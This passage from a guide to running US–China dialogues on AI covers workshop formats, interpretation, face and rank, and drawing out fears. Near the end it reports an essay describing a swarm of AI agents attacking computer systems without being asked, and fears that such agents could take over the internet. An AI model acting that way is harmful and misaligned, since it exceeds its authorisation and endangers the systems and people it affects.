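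An adversarial round seems a poor choice for a US-China meeting on AI. Someone who has just defended the official line in front of colleagues will find it harder to question that line the next morning. Kaufman also found that some Japanese, Burmese and Thai participants had great difficulty arguing this way, and that Japanese students were more willing to write down how they felt. The two sides could instead exchange a page of written positions before they meet, which would show what is in dispute and save half a day. This would not provide the same emotional release, but most AI researchers need that less than people who have lost relatives in a war.

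### Kaufman's parallel teams

Kaufman's programme lasts fifteen days. Most of the first week is training, and the last days cover grief, plans for going home and joint projects. The first three phases of ARIA take days seven to nine, so the central part is about as long as one of Kelman's weekends. Senior AI researchers will not give up two weeks, but organisers can use two of the exercises.

One exercise moves people from single-side teams to mixed teams. Each side first spends twenty minutes in its own room, listing at least five major concessions it could live with and at least five minimum demands it expects from the other side. Everyone then compares the lists, which usually have little in common. The participants next form two mixed teams, and each spends another twenty minutes trying to work out an accommodation. Kaufman expects the mixed teams to do better because they want to bring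 back a result, and because only one of them has to succeed.

If both fail, the facilitators can turn to similar cases. For a workshop on separatist conflicts in the South Caucasus, Kaufman's team broke down the autonomy arrangements of the Åland Islands, Catalonia and Puerto Rico by function, such as language, religion or the economy, and asked participants which features they liked best. The participants agreed on more than the organisers had expected. An AI group stuck on inspections could do the same with the rules for inspecting nuclear plants and chemical factories.

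The lists of concessions are risky, however, because they look like opening bids, and participants who advise their governments may worry that somebody will treat them that way. In an AI workshop, it would be safer for the side teams to list concerns and leave the mixed teams to think of measures.

The other exercise separates producing ideas from judging them. The whole group suggests ideas for thirty to sixty minutes, and nobody may criticise. Two people write the ideas down without recording who suggested them. Participants then mark the ideas they find useful and take a long break, while the facilitators and a few participants sort the ideas by theme. Mixed groups spend an hour or two clarifying the ideas on their theme, rating them from one to five, and rewording them so that outsiders will understand. People can join a group by profession, which Kaufman hopes will make them think less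 as members of a nation. A cyber security specialist may well find it easier to talk to another specialist than to a rival delegation.

### What each format does well, and when to change it

A plenary creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears a statement and knows that everyone else has heard it. If a researcher admits in plenary that an American company would need a week to find out whether one of its models had been stolen, both delegations can refer to the admission for the rest of the meeting. Each side should also summarise the other's fears in plenary, so that the whole of the other side can hear and correct the summary. But speakers are also performing for their own colleagues, perhaps including a superior, and people who get only a few minutes often give a prepared speech. The facilitator should break up the plenary when speakers stop responding to one another, or when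 the next question is too detailed for the whole room.

Members of one side often need to disagree without the other side watching, and a caucus lets them. When prominent Ecuadorians and Peruvians met to discuss their countries' border dispute, Kaufman noticed that attitudes were more hostile in government than in civil society, and most hostile in the military. The participants didn't know which group's needs to present, and eventually presented all three. The public wanted recognition and respect for the dead, the governments were thinking about elections and prestige, and the armed forces had to justify their role and their new weapons. An American delegation with a company researcher, a former defence official and a university professor would also have to decide whose needs to present, and would answer that question more honestly in private.

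A delegation may come back from a caucus with a single agreed line, after which anyone who shows interest in a new idea is breaking ranks. The wording of the caucus's task affects whether this happens. In one of Kaufman's exercises, people for and against a policy such as capital punishment wear different coloured tags and spend ten minutes trying to convert each other. Usually nobody changes tags. He then asks for alternatives that both camps might accept, and a third group can begin to form. A caucus should therefore get a question with several possible answers, such as "What do we disagree about among ourselves?", rather than an instruction to prepare a response. Caucuses are most useful before a side explains its needs and after a heated exchange. Both sides should hold them at the same time, so that neither has to wait and wonder what the other is planning, and the facilitator should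 end them if people start drafting a statement.

Mixed groups are best for working on solutions, which require detail and a lot of back and forth. But most participants miss most of what happens, and each group may become attached to its own plan, as at Fermeda. Organisers can reduce this risk by giving each group a different part of the problem, changing the membership between sessions, and bringing everyone back together before any group has a finished plan to defend. Very small groups also hide the differences within each side. Kelman occasionally arranged meetings between one senior person from each side and found their privacy valuable, but the third party could no longer see how the members of each side dealt with one another.

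### How much time each person gets to speak

Kelman's groups were small enough to do everything at one table. Many meetings are larger, and Fisher and colleagues give 15 to 20 participants as typical of Track II meetings and problem-solving workshops. In a 90-minute session with sixteen participants, eight from each country, consecutive interpretation leaves only about 45 minutes for the participants' own speech, because each speaker pauses while an interpreter repeats the words in the other language. Each person then gets about 2.8 minutes (45 ÷ 16) in a plenary, compared with about 11 minutes (45 ÷ 4) in a mixed group of four.

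The table assumes that two interpreters take turns in each room, that participants share the time equally, and that the chair says nothing.

| Use of 90 minutes | Minutes per person | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| One plenary of sixteen | 2.8 | 2 |
| Two mixed groups of eight | 5.6 | 4 |
| Four mixed groups of four | 11.25 | 8 |
| Two caucuses of eight | 11.25 | 0 |

Four mixed groups with two interpreters each need six more interpreters than a plenary with two. With only one per group, they would need two more than the plenary, but nobody could relieve an interpreter who was getting tired.

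The groups also have to report back, and four five-minute reports take 40 minutes with interpretation. If the organisers added those 40 minutes to the plenary instead, each person would get about 4.1 minutes to speak. Mixed groups therefore give people a little under three times as long to speak, rather than four times.

Single-side caucuses need no interpretation, unless a facilitator who doesn't know the language sits in, so each person gets as much time to speak as in a mixed group of four. Caucuses are much cheaper if the organisers only want quieter people to speak. Mixed groups are worth paying extra interpreters for when those people need the other side to hear them.

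### Why small groups still miss important facts

More speaking time helps only if people use it to say something new, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In a "hidden profile", a group's members together have the information needed to find the best option, but each member's own information points to a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students information about three candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best given all the information. When the experimenters divided the facts among the members so that this was no longer obvious, discussion seldom led the groups to choose that candidate.

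Many experiments followed. A meta-analysis of them, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012), found that groups mentioned facts everyone knew far more often than facts only one member knew. Groups whose members each had only some of the information were also much less likely to find the best option than groups in which every member had all of it.

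Probability explains part of this. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. In a group of four, a fact known to only one member has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a plenary of sixteen, the chance for a fact known to everyone rises to 99.7% (1 − 0.7¹⁶), but a fact known to one person still has at most a 30% chance, and probably less because that person has less time to speak.

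Small groups therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it. Four AI researchers who have all read the same published safety tests will tend to discuss those tests. One of them may know how a Chinese laboratory reports an accident to its ministry, and another may know how long an American company took to notice one, but neither fact will necessarily come up. Organisers can do several things about this:

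- put people with different jobs in each group, as well as people from both countries;
- tell the group what each member knows about, since Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that assigning members expert roles brought out more of the information that only one person had;
- begin with five minutes in which everyone silently writes down something relevant that the others may not know;
- ask people to hold back their preferred solution until they have heard these notes.

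The students in these experiments had no reason to conceal anything, but an AI researcher may keep quiet because an employer or government forbids disclosure. No group exercise should try to bypass that restriction. The facilitator can still ask what kind of information exists and who would have to release it.

### Reporting back without making an offer

When a mixed group returns to the plenary, people listen for who is conceding what. An American who reports that "the Chinese could accept notification within 24 hours" turns a Chinese participant's passing thought into an offer from China. That participant will probably deny it and be more careful in the next session.

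The group should report on options, not people. For example, the reporter might say that the group looked at two ways for one country to warn the other about a serious AI accident. A warning within 24 hours would be timely but might be wrong, while one sent after an investigation would be more reliable but might come too late. The group should always bring back at least two options, because a single one sounds like a proposal. For each option, it should say which fear on each side the option addresses and what problem remains.

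Two people, one from each side, should give the report, and each should explain how the options would help the other country. The listeners should ask clarifying questions before they give their verdicts. During the next break, the facilitators can merge the options from all four groups into one list arranged by theme, so that nobody can trace an item to a group. They should agree with the participants on what happens to the flip charts, because a photograph of one could be mistaken for a draft agreement.

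Testing for consensus needs similar care. Kaufman offers a ladder of six responses, from wholehearted agreement, through "I can live with the decision", to the view that the group has no unity at all. The ladder is more informative than a vote, and people can mark their answers on unsigned slips. But Kaufman also accepts a fair amount of pressure on dissenters, and recalls participants who agreed in the room and withdrew a few days later. One of his remedies is to say in the joint statement that everyone from one side and an overwhelming majority from the other supported it. In US-China talks, both governments would then know which delegation had the dissenter, and in a delegation of eight they might well guess who it was. It would be better to leave out the disputed item or publish no joint statement.

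### A timetable for two and a half days

The following plan is for sixteen participants who want to discuss how each country would learn about a serious AI accident in the other. It keeps Kelman's order and uses mixed groups for the work on solutions.

| Time | Format | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Some weeks before | Separate briefings, 4–5 hours each | Explain the rules, agree on the topic, hear worries, collect a page of written positions |
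| Day 1, 9:00–10:00 | Plenary | Introductions, ground rules, questions |
| 10:30–12:30 | Plenary | Each side describes the debate about AI accidents at home, including its disagreements |
| 14:00–15:00 | Caucuses | Each side decides which needs and fears to explain, and where its members differ |
| 15:30–17:30 | Plenary | Each side explains its needs and fears and answers questions |
| Day 2, 9:00–10:30 | Plenary | Each side summarises the other's account and accepts corrections |
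| 11:00–12:30 | Four mixed groups | Silent notes, then possible solutions |
| 14:00–15:00 | Plenary | Four five-minute reports, then questions of clarification |
| 15:00–15:45 | Break | Facilitators and one person from each side sort the options by theme |
| 15:45–17:15 | Four new mixed groups | Each group develops the options on one theme |
| 17:30–18:15 | Caucuses | Each side lists the obstacles these options would meet at home |
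| Day 3, 9:00–10:30 | Plenary | Short reports from the groups, then obstacles on both sides |
| 11:00–12:30 | Plenary | Ways round the obstacles, who will do what, and what participants may say outside |

Both sessions in mixed groups fall on the second day, so the organisers need the six extra interpreters for only one day. The caucus that evening lets participants say privately that an idea has gone too far, and gives them a night to think about it before they discuss it with the other side. The plan has no room for a crisis simulation, which would need extra time.

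If the meeting falls behind schedule, the organisers should drop a theme from the second afternoon and keep the last session at full length, even though people will have flights to catch. If the last session is shortened, participants would go home with a list of ideas and nobody responsible for any of them.

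## Face, rank and interpretation in US–China meetings

On the second morning of that timetable, each side summarises the other's fears and accepts corrections in front of everyone. This can easily go wrong between American and Chinese scientists. A senior professor may feel humiliated when a younger foreigner corrects the summary, and the mistake may have been the interpreter's. Advice on such meetings usually starts from the partly true idea that Chinese participants care about face and defer to rank. It leaves out much of what makes people careful and tends to overlook the Americans.

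### What face means

Face is the standing a person or delegation has in the eyes of others, which people can give, keep or lose. In 1944 Hu Hsien-chin distinguished two Chinese concepts of it. *Mianzi* is prestige, "a reputation achieved through getting on in life". *Lian* is the community's confidence in a person's moral character, and someone who loses it can no longer function properly in that community. A researcher whose forecast about a new model turns out badly wrong loses some mianzi, while one who hid a dangerous test result from colleagues would lose lian.

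Ho (1980), in *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior*, accepts Hu's distinction but shows that everyday speech blurs it, since people also talk of losing lian over a social failure that has nothing to do with character. Ho adds that much of people's mianzi comes from their position. They may not want more, but they can't safely ignore a challenge to what they have. A former vice-minister may not need praise at a workshop, but will probably notice if the seating plan gives an assistant professor a better seat.

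*Interaction Ritual* (1967), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, describes something very similar in Anglo-American society. People's words and actions express a view of the situation and of themselves, which Goffman calls a "line". Their face is the positive value they claim through that line. People usually let one another's lines stand because they want to protect their own face and other people's. Goffman calls this a "working" acceptance, because they may go along with judgements they do not share. Others then build on the line, and the person who took it becomes stuck with it. A workshop can therefore produce polite agreement that nobody means, and anyone who opens with a firm claim will find it awkward to drop. Goffman also borrows the Chinese idea of giving face, which means helping someone make a better showing than they could have made alone. A chair can give face to a quiet engineer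 by asking about a problem the engineer has solved.

Keevak (2022), in *On Saving Face*, shows that the English phrase "lose face" translates a Chinese expression, but that "save face" is a foreign invention modelled on it. The American missionary Arthur Smith popularised the concept in the 1890s, when Western powers were close to partitioning China, and Western writers used it to explain why China was supposedly backward. Ho is more careful, concluding that Chinese people are more conscious of face than others are, partly because their language has so many expressions for it, and that it is more useful to study how face works in different settings than to rank nations by how much they care about it.

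### A test with 768 students

The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey turned these ideas into face-negotiation theory in 1988. It holds that people everywhere care about face, but that culture and personality affect whose face they worry about. The theory predicts that people who worry about their own face in a conflict will try to dominate, while people who worry about the other person's will look for a joint solution, which the theory calls integrating, or avoid the argument. It originally predicted that people in individualistic countries such as the United States would worry more about their own face, and that people in collectivist countries such as China would worry more about other people's.

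Oetzel and Ting-Toomey (2003) tested this in *Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict* with 208 students in China, 169 in Germany, 206 in Japan and 185 in the United States. Each student recalled a conflict and rated statements about it. Concern for one's own face predicted a dominating style, with a standardised coefficient of 0.42, where 0 would mean no relationship. Concern for the other person's face predicted an integrating style (0.37) and, more weakly, an avoiding style (0.27). The table shows how much of the variation in each style face concerns explained alone, and how much they explained together with the students' self-image and whether their country was individualistic or collectivist.

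| Conflict style | Face concerns alone | Face concerns, self-image and type of country |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating | 19% | 19% |
| Integrating | 14% | 20% |
| Avoiding | 8% | 21% |

Face concerns explained avoidance less well than they explained any other conflict style, though outsiders tend to attribute avoidance to face. The type of country alone accounted for 17% of the variation in avoiding, about twice as much as face concerns did. Students in China and Japan avoided conflict more than the Germans and Americans, scoring 3.03 against 2.16 on a five-point scale, but most of that difference came from something other than the face concerns in the questionnaire. The two groups were almost equally inclined to dominate. Contrary to the theory, the Chinese and Japanese students reported slightly more concern for their own face than the others did.

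The students were recalling conflicts with people of their own gender and cultural group, so the study cannot show how a Chinese engineer would treat an American one. Lun, Smith and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 5,064 students in 24 nations for *Need for approval from others and face concerns*. Differences between the cultural samples accounted for only about 10% of the variation in either kind of face concern, and the rest was among individuals within each sample. A facilitator who knows only that someone is Chinese therefore knows little about how much face will matter to that person.

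Students in this survey also worried more about their own face in conflicts at work than in conflicts with partners, relatives or friends. They reported better outcomes when they had cared about the other person's face, and Lun and colleagues found no sign that this link depended on how much a culture emphasises face. The link may be partly an illusion, because people whose conflicts ended well may remember being more considerate than they were. Still, it suggests that the same courtesy is worth extending to both delegations.

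### Who speaks, and who stays silent

In formal meetings, a Chinese delegation normally has a leader who speaks first and invites others to contribute. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) lists the Chinese participants at an October 2025 meeting in Beijing, starting with the delegation leader, Xu Lin, chairman of an investment fund. An AI strategist from an engineering academy is second, and a dean of integrated circuits is further down. The people who know most about a technical question may be well down such a list and may wait for a signal before speaking.

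Before a session, the facilitator can ask the leader who should answer questions about, say, model testing. In the session, the leader then invites the engineer to speak, which respects the leader's position and lets the engineer answer. The facilitator can also put a ten-minute technical briefing on the agenda under the engineer's name. If the facilitator simply calls on a junior person, that person may glance at the leader and reply very briefly.

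In a 1971 passage that Ho quotes, Richard Solomon, a political scientist who worked on Henry Kissinger's National Security Council staff, wrote that people could lose face by neglecting "the rituals of deference to others" and by failing in their obligations. Solomon's later study of Chinese negotiating behaviour was classified at first because it drew on the official negotiating record. According to the United States Institute of Peace page *Pursuing Interests Through 'Old Friends'*, the study explores how leaders such as Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai managed talks with their American "old friends". These leaders were bargaining with the Nixon, Ford, Carter and Reagan administrations. Scientists at a workshop are not bargaining, so Solomon's point about deference is more relevant to them than a guide to negotiating tactics would be.

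Goffman's account of lines explains why a public correction is harder on the speaker than a private one. The speaker's colleagues have heard the claim and may have built on it, so the speaker has to defend a mistake or retreat in front of them. Suppose a Chinese professor tells the plenary that American companies must submit their most advanced models to the government before release. Under the executive order of June 2026, this review is voluntary. An American who says so at once may start an argument about who has read the order. If the American instead shows the professor the text during the coffee break, the professor can raise the point afterwards as a useful clarification. If the error must be corrected immediately, the facilitator can ask someone to read out the relevant sentence. A correction has probably gone badly if the speaker repeats the claim more forcefully or says nothing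 for the rest of the morning.

Advice written for negotiators can be dangerous in a workshop. The Council on Geostrategy (2023), a British think tank, sensibly warns that attacking the sincerity of Chinese negotiators may make them lose face and react emotionally. It also notes that Chinese negotiators use intermediaries to explain their constraints, a role a facilitator can fill. But it tells its readers never to apologise or admit a mistake, whereas in a workshop, an American who admits a misunderstanding makes it easier for everyone else to do the same.

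Silence is harder to read. A quiet participant may be thinking, waiting for the leader, or unwilling to disagree in public. The facilitator should wait about ten seconds after the interpretation finishes, which will feel long to most Americans. If nobody answers, it helps to ask whether people would rather write something down or return to the question later. The worst mistake is to record silence as consent. The mistake usually becomes clear in the last session, when people object to something they had apparently accepted on the first day.

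Americans also have rank and face to protect. Goffman quotes a senior British civil servant's cynical explanation that a junior clerk's feelings can be ignored when the public interest requires the clerk's removal, while a Permanent Secretary's are "a principal element in the situation". Rank has a similar effect in American delegations, where a young company researcher may hesitate to contradict a retired general, or the head of the foundation that paid for the flights, even if they all use first names. A former official who designed the restrictions on chip exports also has a position to defend.

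### When the caution comes from institutions

Suppose someone asks a Chinese researcher whether her laboratory would warn foreigners if it lost control of a model, and she answers that the question is complicated. Her reason may be cultural, such as wanting to avoid embarrassment. But she may also have needed her university's permission to travel, may have to write a report when she gets home, and may not know which ministry would decide.

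Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how China divides responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration handles online content and algorithms, the industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the security ministries and the military have their own interests. The foreign ministry represents China in international talks, but it lacks the rank, budget and technical capacity to direct the others. A Chinese scientist who speculates about incident reporting could therefore offend an agency that nobody in the room represents.

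The same analysis finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot regulate them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because that person had worked at the AI company Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its test reports. An American evaluator who saw this might be very careful at a meeting with Chinese scientists, and people would not attribute that caution to American culture.

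Travel difficulties in both directions, trade restrictions and security rules affect who comes to these meetings and how freely they talk. The American and Chinese participants in the October 2025 dialogue jointly asked Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors and to avoid "unjustified visa denials". In 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on a trade blacklist, which Asia Society expects would make its participation in official talks awkward. Americans with security clearances have to report certain foreign contacts.

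The anthropologist Kevin Avruch has long criticised treating culture as a fixed script that every member of a nation follows. People belong to several cultures at once, including those of their profession and employer, and draw on them differently as circumstances change. Research on Chinese diplomacy supports this view. *Chinese Official Negotiators* (2012), published by the Swedish research institute ISDP, identifies four types of negotiator, namely those who avoid, those who accommodate, those who persuade and those who solve problems. It attributes these types to a combination of Confucian tradition, revolutionary culture, bureaucracy and international conventions. If officials of one government vary that much, a facilitator should not expect a room of scientists to behave alike.

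The script can also give people a reason to dislike one another. According to the US-China Business Council's *Negotiations, Chinese Style*, Americans may see Chinese negotiators as inefficient, vague and perhaps dishonest, while the Chinese see Americans as impersonal, impulsive and too focused on immediate gains. An American who thinks a vague answer is dishonest will probably not ask who would have to approve a clearer one.

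A facilitator can often work out why a Chinese researcher is holding back. If she speaks freely at dinner but not in plenary, the audience is probably the problem, and a smaller group or a caucus may help. If she will discuss published model tests anywhere but not incident reports, even in private, she probably lacks permission. Tact won't solve that, so the facilitator should ask, "Who would have to agree before you could talk about this?" The facilitator should ask the Americans the same question, since their employers' lawyers may have set equally strict limits.

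### Seating and matched seniority

Organisers can seat the delegations in facing rows with the leaders in the middle, or mix everyone around one table. Facing rows are familiar and make each leader's position clear, but they encourage an exchange of speeches. People looking at their own leader before answering is the warning sign. Mixed seating makes conversation easier, but it can separate people from their interpreters or leave a leader in an odd corner. A leader who is unhappy about this may not complain, but may take little part. A reasonable compromise is to use facing rows for the opening session and mixed seating after the first break, and to show both co-chairs the plan a week ahead.

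Small details may matter more than Americans expect. *The Chinese at the Negotiating Table* (Wilhelm, 1994) draws on interviews with more than forty people, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean officials. According to its foreword, Chinese negotiators followed a consistent pattern, down to their clothes and the way they wanted the chairs to face. The host controls most such details, so the two countries should take turns hosting or meet in a third country. A Carnegie Endowment article on earlier diplomacy complains that Americans repeatedly gave in to demands to negotiate in Beijing.

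Matching participants by seniority is harder because the two countries' institutions don't correspond. CAISI is a US government agency. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the body that sounds most like its Chinese counterpart, is a network of institutions and does not itself test models. If the organisers match people by title, both sides may consist of former officials who can only promise to check when asked a technical question. If they match people by expertise, an eminent professor may sit opposite a much younger company researcher and address every answer to the American chair instead.

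Matching the delegation leaders by rank and everyone else by expertise usually works best. The organisers can then send round short biographies that explain why a young researcher is there, for example because she ran the tests under discussion. Participants in the October 2025 dialogue also called for more technical experts on government delegations. The lack of such experts had been a weakness of the 2024 Geneva meeting between the two governments.

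### Questions sent ahead

Sending questions two or three weeks ahead gives participants time to find out what they are allowed to say and to prepare in a second language. If they first hear a question in the room, they may have to answer that they need to consult. Several such answers in a row mean the organisers should have sent the question earlier. But sending questions early can also lead to a single approved text, in which case different participants will use the same phrases.

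Organisers can get round this by sending the factual questions in advance and leaving the follow-ups for the meeting. For example, they could ask beforehand how a laboratory in each country reports a serious accident, and ask in the room which part of that procedure worries people most. They should also address each question to a named person, because a question to a whole delegation goes to its leader, who may feel obliged to give an agreed answer.

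### Consecutive or simultaneous interpretation

Consecutive interpretation takes up about half of every session. In simultaneous interpretation, the interpreter talks while the speaker does, usually from a booth, and participants listen through headsets. Using simultaneous interpretation in the plenary of sixteen would double each person's speaking time to about 5.6 minutes.

Simultaneous interpretation saves time, but the interpreter can't ask what a speaker meant, and few people in the room will hear both versions and notice a mistake. Errors show up as answers that don't fit the question. Consecutive interpretation lets bilingual participants compare the two versions and gives everyone time to think before replying. It fails when speakers go on too long, because the other side then hears only a summary, as when an interpreter covers six minutes of speech in two.

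Simultaneous interpretation suits briefings and reports, while consecutive interpretation is better when each side explains its fears and the other summarises them. Organisers also have to decide who employs the interpreters. If each delegation brings its own, the interpreters can check each other's work, but participants may worry that an interpreter from a ministry will report what they say. Independent interpreters avoid that problem but are less likely to know the subject.

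Interpreters need briefing on AI terms. The usual Chinese term for an AI agent, for example, is *zhinengti*, but an interpreter from a commercial background might say *daili*, which also means a representative or sales agent. A question about whether agents should be able to sign contracts would then sound like one about company law. The organisers should send the interpreters the slides and a list of terms a week ahead, and arrange an hour-long call with one engineer from each side. The participants themselves need to discuss some words, such as *anquan*, which covers both safety and security.

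One bilingual participant from each side can be allowed to interrupt when a term is mistranslated. They should question the translation, not the speaker. Sometimes a speaker who regrets a remark will blame the interpreter. The chair should warn the interpreters beforehand that this may happen, and should usually not challenge the speaker when it does, because blaming the interpreter lets the speaker take back the remark without losing face.

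### Meeting in English only

Many organisers will be tempted to do without interpreters, because most leading AI research appears in English and many Chinese researchers have studied or worked abroad. Direct conversation is also faster and cheaper, and people can talk at meals without help.

But holding a meeting in English can keep people who trained and worked entirely in China from speaking. They may include senior engineers, security specialists and former officials, who may know the most about how Beijing makes decisions. It can also upset the delegation's hierarchy, because a fluent young researcher ends up speaking for a more senior colleague, which may make both uncomfortable. The Americans may not notice any of this, since the people they talk to all speak good English.

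The organisers can check whether language is keeping some participants quiet by noting how long each person speaks. If three of the eight Chinese participants do most of the talking, and the others become lively in Chinese during the breaks, language is a likely cause. Even fluent speakers may say less and choose safer words than they would in their first language.

Letting participants speak whichever language they prefer, with interpreters available throughout, often works well. The organisers should provide interpretation for everyone and not ask in front of the group who needs it. Few senior people will admit publicly that their English is poor, and few Americans who say they speak Chinese will admit that they can't discuss model testing in it.

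## Drawing out the fears behind stated positions

People seldom state their fears when they make demands, so listeners can understand a demand and still not know what the speaker is afraid of. Whether participants learn anything new from Kelman's exchange of needs and fears depends largely on the facilitator's questions.

### From a position to a fear

A position usually protects a need, and people hold on to the position because they expect someone to threaten that need. Kelman attributes conflicts to neglected needs for identity, security, recognition, autonomy and justice. When a speaker keeps repeating a demand, the facilitator can look for one of these needs behind it.

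Suppose an American participant says that the United States must keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The facilitator asks what the restrictions protect. The participant answers that they give American companies time to repair weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before a rival's models can find them, so the need behind her position is security. The facilitator then asks what would happen without that time, and she describes military hackers cutting off a city's electricity. The group can examine this threat perception, whereas it could only have supported or opposed the restrictions.

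Five questions do most of this work:

- "What would that protect?" leads from the position to the need.
- "What would happen if you didn't get it?" leads from the need to the fear.
- "Who would do it, and how?" makes the fear specific.
- "Is your worry that they could do it, or that they would?" separates ability from intention.
- "What have you seen that makes you expect it?" gives the listeners some evidence to consider.

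Whether a participant fears the other side's abilities or its intentions matters because the remedies differ. Someone who fears what China could do will want limits or inspections that work even if Beijing's intentions are bad. Someone who mainly fears what China intends to do may also find an explanation or a public commitment helpful. Facilitators should be careful with "Why do you insist on that?" because it invites people to defend their position again.

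### Stating and restating the fears

The full procedure has five steps.

1. In a caucus, each side writes down three or four fears, each as a sentence about who might do what and with what result. It also decides what it will not discuss.
2. One side reads out its fears and explains them. The listeners may ask what something means, but they may not rebut it, even if they think it is factually wrong. They can write down the error and raise it later.
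3. A listener restates each fear in his or her own words, without comment. The speaker says what is missing or wrong, and the listener tries again until the speaker accepts the restatement.
4. The sides change roles.
5. Both sides take the fears one at a time and ask what would reduce each of them. The people who hold the fear answer first.

If each side has four fears, and each fear takes two attempts of two minutes to restate, the restatements take 16 minutes per side. Consecutive interpretation doubles this to 32 minutes per side, or 64 in total, which leaves 26 minutes of a 90-minute session for factual corrections.

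The facilitator should explain before anyone begins that restating a fear does not mean agreeing with it. A restatement that contains "but" has usually turned into a rebuttal. A speaker may accept a poor summary out of politeness, especially if a senior person gave it. The facilitator can check by asking the speaker to name one thing the summary left out.

### Experiments on hearing and being heard

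In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) tested something similar to the middle part of this procedure. They called describing your own group's difficulties to an opponent "perspective-giving", and summarising an opponent's difficulties "perspective-taking". Their first experiment took place in Phoenix, Arizona, six months after the state passed a harsh immigration law, and involved 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants. The second involved 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv and 65 Palestinians in Ramallah.

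Participants spent 20 to 30 minutes in a text chat, with silent video, with a trained assistant from the other group. The experimenters randomly assigned people either to write about their own group's problems and read the partner's summary, or to summarise what the partner had written without adding opinions. In the Middle East, a third set of people had no partner, but read an essay from the other side and wrote their own. Everyone answered nine questions about the other group before and afterwards. The table gives the average change on a 100-point scale, where a positive number means a warmer attitude.

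| Group | Described own side's problems to a partner | Summarised a partner's problems | Read and wrote without a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | not tested |
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | not tested |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | −0.05 |

Bruneau and Saxe conclude that the weaker group in a conflict benefits more from being heard, and the stronger group from listening. The Palestinian results support the claim about the weaker group well. Writing to an Israeli partner raised Palestinians' average attitude score from about 35 points to 43, while writing a similar amount with no recipient had no effect. Their attitudes also improved more when they thought the partner had summarised them well, but not when they found the partner likeable or empathetic. This is a good reason to insist on accurate restatements.

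The rest of the pattern is less certain. Mexican immigrants who described their problems showed no reliable improvement, and the differences among the three Israeli conditions could have been due to chance. Bruneau and Saxe attribute the pattern to power, but they did not test this by measuring how powerful the participants felt. The assistants' scripts did not blame the other side as a whole, which made the assistants easier to listen to than many real opponents. A week after the second experiment, no significant effect remained in either group.

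The fall among Mexican immigrants is a warning to facilitators that asking a weaker group to summarise a stronger group's complaints can make attitudes worse. Stronger groups can react badly too. Bruneau and Saxe cite a study by Vorauer and Sasaki in which white Canadians who expected blame tried to take a Native woman's perspective. They kept their stereotypes and became less willing to meet a Native Canadian.

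These experiments did not test asking each side to do both tasks, as a workshop does. It still seems sensible for the side with less power over the subject to speak first and hear its views summarised before it summarises the other side's. In a discussion of chips, that would be the Chinese participants. If neither side has a clear advantage, the facilitator can toss a coin.

### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

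The September 2026 argument over slowing down AI shows how much stated positions can differ from the fears behind them. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would let outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call.

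Most of the replies were statements of position. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and called on everyone to work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and its reporters concluded in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) that the companies wanted to maintain their market dominance.

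Washington had no single position either. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because the United States would lose its lead. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China.

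China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about the dangers of AI that same weekend, though a reader of these statements alone would conclude that some Americans were afraid of AI and China was not. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported both the warning and Beijing's refusal to slow AI development.

Chen's fears partly overlap with American ones. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's concern that hostile forces are using generated media and automated accounts to spread political rumours, and that AI is making it easier to attack critical infrastructure. Chen also objected to countries restricting access to technology in the name of national security, and called for more research on chips and software. 金融界's Chinese-language summary, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026),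 adds that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as landmarks in the growing cyber threat.

Amodei feared that AI systems would soon build their successors faster than people could learn to control them. The essay also described a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. ABC News adds the more familiar fear that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in "grave danger".

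Other Chinese experts had described their concerns in May, when the two governments agreed to resume official talks. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises several of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments and compliance rules that the United States defined alone.

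The fears in the next table are ones people reported in published sources. The needs in the last column are guesses a facilitator might make, and participants would have to confirm them.

| Side | Reported fear | Source | Possible need (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
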